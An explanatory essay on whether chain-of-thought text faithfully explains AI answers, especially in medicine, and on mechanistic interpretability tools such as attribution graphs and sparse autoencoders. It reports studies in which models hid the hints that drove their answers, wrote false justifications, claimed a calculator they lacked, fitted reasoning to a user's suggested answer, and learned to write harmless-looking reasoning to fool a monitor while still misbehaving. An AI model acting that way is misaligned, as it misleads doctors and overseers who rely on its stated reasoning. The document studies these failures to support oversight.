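Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They call a chain faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. In the case of the blood clot, the swollen calf would have to make a difference to the answer, the answer would have to come from the stated reasons, and the chain would have to disclose every critical influence, though not every calculation.

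They add that the reasoning should be sound, meaning that it follows logical or professional standards. (Luo and colleagues used "unsound" differently, for an explanation that cites something with no influence.) The paper contradicts itself by saying that soundness is not strictly required and then calling all four conditions jointly necessary. The first position is better, because a chain that accurately records a model's bad reasoning is faithful and very useful to whoever has to find the mistake.

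Their next premise is that real chains often fail these conditions. Some contain errors that the model corrects without comment. For example, a chain may give the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13. A careful reader can catch this, but other failures don't show in the text. Researchers examining a model's internals have observed it working backwards from an answer that someone had suggested.

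Barez and colleagues also give a general reason to expect such failures. A language model processes many things in parallel, and several internal routes may lead to the same answer, but a chain is a single sequence of words and usually describes one route. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. Parallel processing makes omissions likely, but a chain can still be faithful, because by their own definition it only has to state what mattered. A one-page discharge letter can do this for a month-long hospital stay.

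Training can make a model's written reasoning an even less reliable explanation of its answer. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which the paper cites, models rewarded for reasoning that a monitor found harmless learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave. A company might face a similar problem if it trained a medical model to write reasoning that doctors rate highly.

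The last premise is that people rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chains of thought and had GPT-4o sort them by what they said about interpretability. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety case depended on the chain accurately describing the model's internal workings. This was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers in law and finance. These numbers are small, but the argument requires only that some people in such fields rely on unverified chains.

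### Hints that change the answer

Most of the evidence for unfaithful chains of thought comes from experiments with hints. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In an early test, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

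Those models had no special training in reasoning. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two that did. When these models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

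Afolabi and colleagues applied the method to medicine by adding a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. They asked for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. When the hint was wrong, the results were as follows.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
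| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. The researchers also tried a version of Turpin's trick that used the position of the answers, but it had almost no effect on these models.

The gap between Claude and the other two models may partly reflect different kinds of text. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden tokens before they write anything visible, so the few sentences they wrote before the answer may have justified a choice they had already made. Claude had little room for hidden reasoning because the researchers limited its output to 300 tokens.

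Prompts also rarely contain a line announcing the correct answer. Whoever wrote such a line already knows about it, and a model may treat it as an instruction. A diagnosis in an old referral letter is the nearest equivalent in a hospital. If an assistant repeats a wrong diagnosis from the letter and defends it with the patient's symptoms, the doctor may think the assistant reached it independently of the letter.

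In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment with redacted quotations, the model reasoned again after each redaction. The experiment therefore could not show whether the original chain of reasoning had affected the original answer, although they describe it as a test of whether individual reasoning steps were causal. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed ways of assessing clinical reasoning and found no other clinical study of this type, so there is little direct evidence about medical reasoning chains.

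### Chains that carry a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. When they repeated the usual test on three small models, it classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. They then examined those chains in other ways.

One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to the original answer. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains. The figure was 60% for one small Llama model with one type of hint, and it reached 72% in tests on two larger models.

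They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain. Let the old chain be the one a model writes without the hint, and the new chain the one it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. Then, writing *P* for the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = *P*(with hint, old chain) − *P*(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = *P*(no hint, new chain) − *P*(no hint, old chain)

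Suppose the hint is a referral letter that suggests a blood clot. With no letter and the old chain, written without it, the model names a clot 10% of the time. Adding the letter but keeping the old chain raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Leaving out the letter but using the new chain, written with it, raises the rate from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Much of the letter's effect would then come through the new chain, perhaps because it emphasizes the swollen calf and skips the fever, even though it never mentions the letter.

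When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three question sets. Results for the larger models were mixed. With one type of hint, Qwen3-32B's chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely.

These results are strong evidence that a written chain can influence the model's answer. But the doctor who reads the new chain still learns only that the calf supported the diagnosis, not that the letter had led the model to concentrate on the calf. The same chain can help cause the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava show, and still leave out another cause, as the hint tests show. A reader needs to know about the letter's influence to predict what the model would do without it.

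Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models often omit hints just to be brief. To test this, they ran each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance rose to about 90% over 16 runs with one model, but stayed below 50% with the other two small models. For hints in formatting or metadata, it hardly rose. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would also reach about 90% over 16 runs, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A doctor normally reads one chain, but comparing several might reveal influences that a single chain leaves out.

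### How the rates depend on the judge

The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on how one decides whether a chain mentions a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful. Adding language models as judges raised the figure to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet, accepted a mention only if the hint played a real part in the reasoning, and it classified 69.7% as faithful. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points.

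So the 25% and 39% from Anthropic's test depend partly on how the test was done. Barez and colleagues cite another study, with different methods, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. Comparisons within one study are safer. In the study they cite, DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning, mentioned hints only 7% of the time, which suggests that such training can make chains of thought more complete.

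Critics of hint tests have the same difficulty. Of the chains that Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge classified as mentioning a hint, only 36% did, and the judge missed 69% of the chains that mentioned one. They repeated two of their tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's wording, and their conclusions held. But while the share of chains that fail to acknowledge an influence varies with the judging method, it is about 30% even with the strictest of the three.

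### When a model needs its written steps

A different reply is that on hard problems the written steps are part of the calculation. A model that must answer immediately makes one pass through its layers before it produces the first token of the answer, and writing out steps first gives it many more. In Savage and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and 31% with neither, although the examples may account for some of the gain.

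If a model cannot work out a drug dose without writing the steps, a mistake in one step will probably carry through to the answer, and a pharmacist who finds it has probably found why the dose is wrong. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps may be part of the computation on such tasks, and they recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They add that some models improve even when they produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, so a better score with written steps does not prove that the meaning of the words mattered. A researcher could check by changing the patient's weight in the steps from 70 to 50 kilograms and letting the model continue. If the dose stays the same, the model is not using the weight in the steps.

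Newer models need written steps for fewer problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to an account of AISI's results in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes at most. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better before further training also reason better without a written chain. They expect chains to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.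 A hospital that switches to a stronger model may therefore get better answers, but with written reasoning that contributes less to them.

### What a doctor can infer from a chain

A chain of thought can suggest what affected the model's answer. If it mentions the swollen calf, the calf may well have affected the answer, and the doctor can test this by removing it from the prompt and asking again several times. The chain is stronger evidence when the task needs many steps and the model does badly without writing them out. The doctor can infer much less from what the chain omits. A chain that never mentions the referral letter, the patient's sex or an earlier diagnosis is poor evidence that these had no effect.

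The chain can tell the doctor more about the patient, because many of its statements are open to checking whatever produced them. Savage and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what such checking is worth. Start with GPT-4's accuracy of 78% and suppose that a reader finds no false logic in the rationale. The probability that the answer is right becomes

0.78 × 0.82 / (0.78 × 0.82 + 0.22 × 0.35) ≈ 0.89

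If the reader does find false logic, the probability that the answer is right falls to about 50%. On a harder set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 was right only 34% of the time with the prompt that listed possible diagnoses. If errors were equally common in its rationales there, a rationale with no false logic would raise the probability to just 55%. These figures are for an old model, and a busy doctor would miss some of the errors that the researchers found. But they show that a rationale without errors is much weaker evidence that the answer is right when the case is difficult, which is when a doctor is most likely to want help.

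A persuasive chain of thought may also hide a mistake. Exame describes an AISI security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Other experiments have found that reading the chain of thought helps monitors, and checking another model's actions differs from a doctor checking a diagnosis. Still, the result is a reason for doctors to look at the patient's record before reading the model's account of it.

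In the case of the suspected clot, the doctor can examine the leg. A swollen calf two weeks after a knee operation is a good reason to order a scan, even if the model took the diagnosis from the referral letter. But if it did, the model's answer only repeats the letter's diagnosis and doesn't count as a second opinion.

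## How a mechanistic explanation is built

A model can take a diagnosis from an old referral letter without mentioning the letter in its chain of thought. Mechanistic interpretability researchers therefore look for the causes of an answer in the model's activations. They identify the parts of the model that seem to have produced the answer, work out how those parts affect one another, and test this explanation by changing the parts.

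### What the explanation must contain

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network and its next-token probabilities. It leaves out the software around the network, including the random draw that picks a token and the search that fetches a patient's documents. When Saint-Luc's assistant omitted pathology results because the system had indexed them incorrectly, studying the network could not have revealed the cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat reading a chain of thought as a system-level method. They accept that someone could study whole systems causally, and say that researchers focus on models for historical reasons.

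An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model, such as patterns of activations. It excludes fictions, such as treating a chatbot as if it had beliefs and intentions, even when they help people predict what it will do.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the process from prompt to output without gaps. The ward staff's rule that their assistant recommends a falls assessment for everyone over 75 would not qualify, because it describes only a correlation. The definition also excludes statements of purpose, such as "the model warns against ibuprofen to protect the kidneys", and general laws, such as "larger models make fewer mistakes".

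An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could contradict its predictions. "The model weighed all the clinical evidence" is not falsifiable because it would fit any answer. A claim that the model suggested a blood clot because of a particular pattern of activations can be tested, since suppressing that pattern should make the suggestion less likely.

A mechanistic explanation has to match the steps a model takes as well as its answers. One calculator may work out 15 × 4 by adding 15 four times, and another by doubling 15 twice. Both show 60, but a description of how the first works would be wrong about the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer.

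Explanations that seem to meet the four requirements can still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A causal explanation has to refer to parts of the model. In each layer, a stage called attention mixes information between tokens. Thousands of neurons then process each token separately, and each neuron computes a single number. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as the parts of an explanation. A well-known example, a neuron in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

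The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron and represents it as a pattern across several. Here is how two neurons could represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pregnancy | 1 | 0 |
| Gallstones | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Meningitis | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Gallstones and meningitis give neuron 1 the same value, but each of the three concepts gives the two neurons a different pair of values. If a text mentions pregnancy and gallstones, the values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, which no other combination produces. If it mentions all three concepts, the values cancel to zero, as if it mentioned none. The arrangement therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, as in most text.

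### Separating the features

A feature is a pattern of activations that responds to a recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder turns a list of activations, *h*, into a list of feature strengths, *z*, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. According to Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, who reviewed 138 studies, a common objective is to minimise the average of

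‖*h* − *b* − *Dz*‖² + *λ* Ω(*z*)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. *D* holds one pattern for each feature, like the rows of the table above, and *b* is a constant. Ω(*z*) is a penalty for using features, and *λ* sets its weight, as it does for the penalty on extra rules in CORELS. If each active feature adds 0.01 to the total that training minimizes, three features with an error of 0.05 give a lower total (0.08) than twenty with an error of 0.01 (0.21).

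This objective includes nothing about medicine or meaning. Researchers name a feature afterwards, by reading the texts that activate it most, and they can get the name wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features for adding two-digit numbers, where they could check every possible input. They found that a feature they had thought represented sums ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts.

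The features may also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for American cities might stay inactive for New York because New York has its own feature. An inactive heart-disease feature would therefore be poor evidence that the model had not represented a patient's heart disease.

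An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how the model computed it. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues developed, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

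*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ

Here *x*ₗ is the model's activations at layer *l*, *a*ₗ is the strengths of the features there, and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. *E* and *D* are numbers that training determines, and the sum runs over all layers *k* up to *l*. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + *λ* Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(*c* × *d*ₗᵢ × *a*ₗᵢ)

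where *y*ₗ is the neurons' real output, *c* is a constant and *d*ₗᵢ measures how much feature *i* writes to the layers it affects. The tanh function starts at zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about *λ* however strong it is. The penalty therefore works roughly as a count of active features.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features. Only about a hundred were typically active on any one token.

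### From a substitute model to a graph

Substituting the transcoder's features for the neurons gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer research model, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for about half of the prompts. Although the test left out the easiest predictions, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is not good enough to explain it.

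Researchers therefore correct the substitute model for each prompt. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's activations, they add the difference as an error node, a number that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention. These corrections force the substitute to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match does not prove that the two work in the same way. Because the corrections differ from prompt to prompt, a hospital would need a new analysis for every patient and for each new question about the same patient.

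With attention held fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature's total input is the sum of these influences. For example, if a pregnancy feature has a strength of 5 and its connection to a diagnosis feature has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 3.0 to the diagnosis feature's input. If high blood pressure contributes 1.6 and headache 0.2, the total is 4.8, and pregnancy accounts for almost two thirds of it. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows between prompt tokens, features, error nodes and possible outputs.

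The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the features that affect the output least, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group features with related meanings by hand and draw a simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough, so the diagrams depend on human judgement. As a safeguard, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose their labels and groups in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* before they measured the effects of changing the features.

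Because the attention is copied, a graph includes the information that attention moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model picked that word rather than another. They also asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in front of the right date but did not show how the model knew which date was right. They call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

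This matters in medicine because many tests of medical models use multiple-choice questions. A hospital's AI assistant may also have twenty documents in its prompt. If a doctor asks why it relied on an old letter instead of yesterday's scan, part of the answer involves attention.

The graphs normally leave out inactive features too, although inactivity can be part of the cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They traced the mistake to the familiar-name features, which were weakly active and held back the refusal. They could find this only because they already had an idea of which inactive features to include. Explaining why a model failed to mention a diagnosis could raise the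 same difficulty.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Because the graph describes a substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers run the original and alter its activations along a feature's pattern, which weakens, reverses or strengthens the feature. If they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, they would also remove whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

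*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

where *z*′ is the edited list of feature strengths.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Texas lay between "Dallas" and "Austin". If the model relied on these features, suppressing them and activating features for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers did this, and the answer changed as predicted. The graph also contained a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as going through Texas.

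In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first off in the original model. The predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse in later ones. The researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the layer where the effect is largest, so their tests support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual arrows.

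Even when an edit changes the answer as predicted, it may not show how the model originally produced that answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers altered a pattern with two components. One tracked the concept they were studying but had no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second and so changed the answer by a route the model had not been using. Redundancy can also hide the effect of editing a feature that the model did use, as it can in deletion tests.

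The survey therefore counts a predicted change in behaviour as moderate evidence for a mechanism. Stronger evidence would come from experiments that change the prompt's meaning, control for reconstruction error and test alternative routes.

### A diagnosis that the model had not written

One of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", and the model had not yet written it.

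In the attribution graph, features for pregnancy and for the woman's symptoms and test results fed into a group of preeclampsia features, some of which respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia". Pregnancy influenced this group most, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would support the diagnosis, including the two in the model's likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time.

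Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

Suppressing the features tests this by removing the model's inference while leaving every symptom in the prompt. Deleting facts from the prompt could not have done so, because the diagnosis, like the newborn's DiGeorge syndrome, was not stated there. The new answer also suggests that the suppression did more than damage the model generally, because a question about appetite fits the rival diagnosis in the graph, and general damage might have produced almost anything. A good further test would be to activate the preeclampsia features for a woman with ordinary gallstones and see whether the model asks about her eyesight.

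After answering, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign of severe disease. The experiment supports the first part, because the inferred diagnosis affected the answer. It does not show whether the danger of the symptom also affected the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also stress that this was a single textbook case and that their diagram shows only part of what was active in the model.

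### A question about chest pain

The researchers understood less about the case of a 45-year-old man who had been tired and increasingly breathless for a month and whose ankles swelled by evening. The model's question to him was about chest pain. In the graph, features for swollen ankles and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the output, and the listed symptoms only weakly influenced those features. The rest of the influence on them may have come from attention or the error nodes, which the graph does not explain.

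Chest pain is useful to ask about because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions this way, or whether the immediate danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced it. A simple association between heart trouble and chest pain would have produced the same question.

The model's written rationale was much clearer. It listed the man's symptoms, named heart failure as a possible cause, and explained that chest pain would make the case more urgent. A doctor might well find this convincing, but the graph neither confirms nor contradicts it.

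Lindsey and colleagues estimate roughly that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the cases in their paper from these successes, so the cases don't show how well the method would work on a typical hospital question.

### Real and invented calculations

The same researchers used graphs to check chains of thought on three arithmetic problems. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it got the answer by taking the square root of 64, so its written reasoning was faithful.

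The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it did not have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. This conclusion is less certain than the first, because the graph could be incomplete and leave out a calculation.

In the third problem, the model again had to find the cosine of 23,423 and then multiply it by 5. This time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for 0.8. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer.

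The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. Someone who checked only the number might have concluded that the model had calculated it.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought ended at whatever answer the user had suggested, while in the square-root problem the model always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This second test requires no access to the model's internals and is enough to show that the suggestion affected the cosine answer, while the graph also shows how it did so.

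The graph does not explain why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, and they point out that auditing a model would be harder without knowing what might be wrong with it.

### The methods in late 2026

Researchers outside the big companies can now build such graphs for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library used to train a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B. Training took 17 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Saint-Luc's model has roughly 200 times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B.

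The library's graphs reached about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from identified sources instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only routes from prompt to output that avoid error nodes entirely. High scores mean that researchers can follow most of the substitute's calculation, but they still need interventions to test whether the original model works the same way.

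Lamsiyah and colleagues' October 2026 survey reports mixed results for sparse autoencoders. In some studies, researchers trained them on language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing, and in several settings obtained interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Such scores therefore cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Simpler tools can also work better when researchers already know what they are looking for. In one benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, adjusting the activations directly scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a method based on autoencoder features. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

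The survey therefore advises researchers who know which concept they are looking for to begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. A hospital could start with one to check whether a model's activations contain information about the patient's sex. Autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Some researchers now doubt that they need a substitute model. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons in the early image model. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron that responded to cats and cars also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, so it may detect pointed shapes. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan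 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

Chance could shift that 70% by only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. Nanda also doubts that describing neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete explanation, since neurons may act differently in combination.

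More technical studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics have little else in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

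If these results hold for larger models, researchers could study a model's own neurons and avoid the errors a substitute introduces, though they would still have to explain attention.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors increasingly need to read the activations.

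Some newer tools identify concepts without building a graph. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For the pregnant patient, such a tool might list preeclampsia and perhaps gallbladder disease. Researchers would still have to suppress each concept to learn which had led the model to ask about her eyesight.

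## Who can use mechanistic explanations

Suppressing a concept inside a model takes far more work than deleting a line from its prompt. It is worthwhile mainly when the model has inferred the relevant fact, such as a patient's diagnosis or race, from other details. How someone can use the result depends on their job.

### What developers can repair

Developers can act on a mechanistic explanation by changing the model or its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this fault with a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when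 the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they then found such examples. Only the developer could search the training data, although a customer could have noticed the fault.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated much of the work of building and labelling attribution graphs. They applied their method to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medication advice, and found groups of neurons that affected how often this happened. Switching off some groups nearly eliminated the dangerous advice, though other changes made more of the replies incoherent.

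The largest medical study of this kind uses the billing codes that hospitals already assign to each discharge summary to record the patient's diagnoses. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used the codes on 8,617 summaries to search eleven open Qwen and Gemma models for features that match 17 broad groups of disease, such as circulatory or respiratory. In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a group ranked a summary from that group above one from outside it about 80% to 92% of the time.

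Adding a group's pattern to Qwen3-8B's activations while it classified a summary raised the probability of the correct group from about 38% to 44%. The gains in the six Gemma models were at most two percentage points, and in two of them random patterns of the same strength worked equally well.

Three models also wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 summaries each. Adding the pattern produced between 1.1 and 2.3 more correct answers per hundred. But the researchers chose the pattern based on the correct answer, which pushed the model towards the group it was supposed to name. They suggest that a hospital could choose the pattern based on the department instead. That might work for most patients on a heart ward, but not for a patient whose breathlessness comes from the lungs, and adding the wrong pattern made the answers worse.

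In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) mapped which layers of five models handle age, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama3.3-70B, they placed age in the first few layers and drugs roughly between layers 15 and 45. They also found a jump in how the model represents age between ages 17 and 18. They hope developers will use the maps to decide which layers to retrain, for example to remove a bias.

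But finding information in a layer does not show that changing that layer will help. In Qwen3-8B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could identify the disease group about equally well at most depths, yet adding the pattern had more than ten times as much effect at some of those depths as at others. Two of the four methods behind the maps test changes, by removing a layer or replacing its output, so developers have good reason to give those two more weight.

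### Looking for race in the activations

A hospital evaluator usually can't retrain a model, but can decide whether to buy it, which tasks to allow and what instructions to put in every prompt. To test for racial bias, the evaluator can change the stated race in a set of notes and compare the answers. This test misses bias that arises when the model infers race from other details in the notes. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) reports that only 4.3% of the discharge summaries it used mentioned race.

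Researchers studied two small Google models, gemma-2-2B and gemma-2-9B. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's features whether a patient had identified as Black or white. In both models, the most useful feature responded to "African American", as one would hope, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and time in prison.

To test whether the feature could affect answers, Ahsan and Wallace asked two models whether each patient in 500 summaries of hospital stays was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models had to state the patient's race before answering and usually gave it as Black, but none of their written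 reasons mentioned race.

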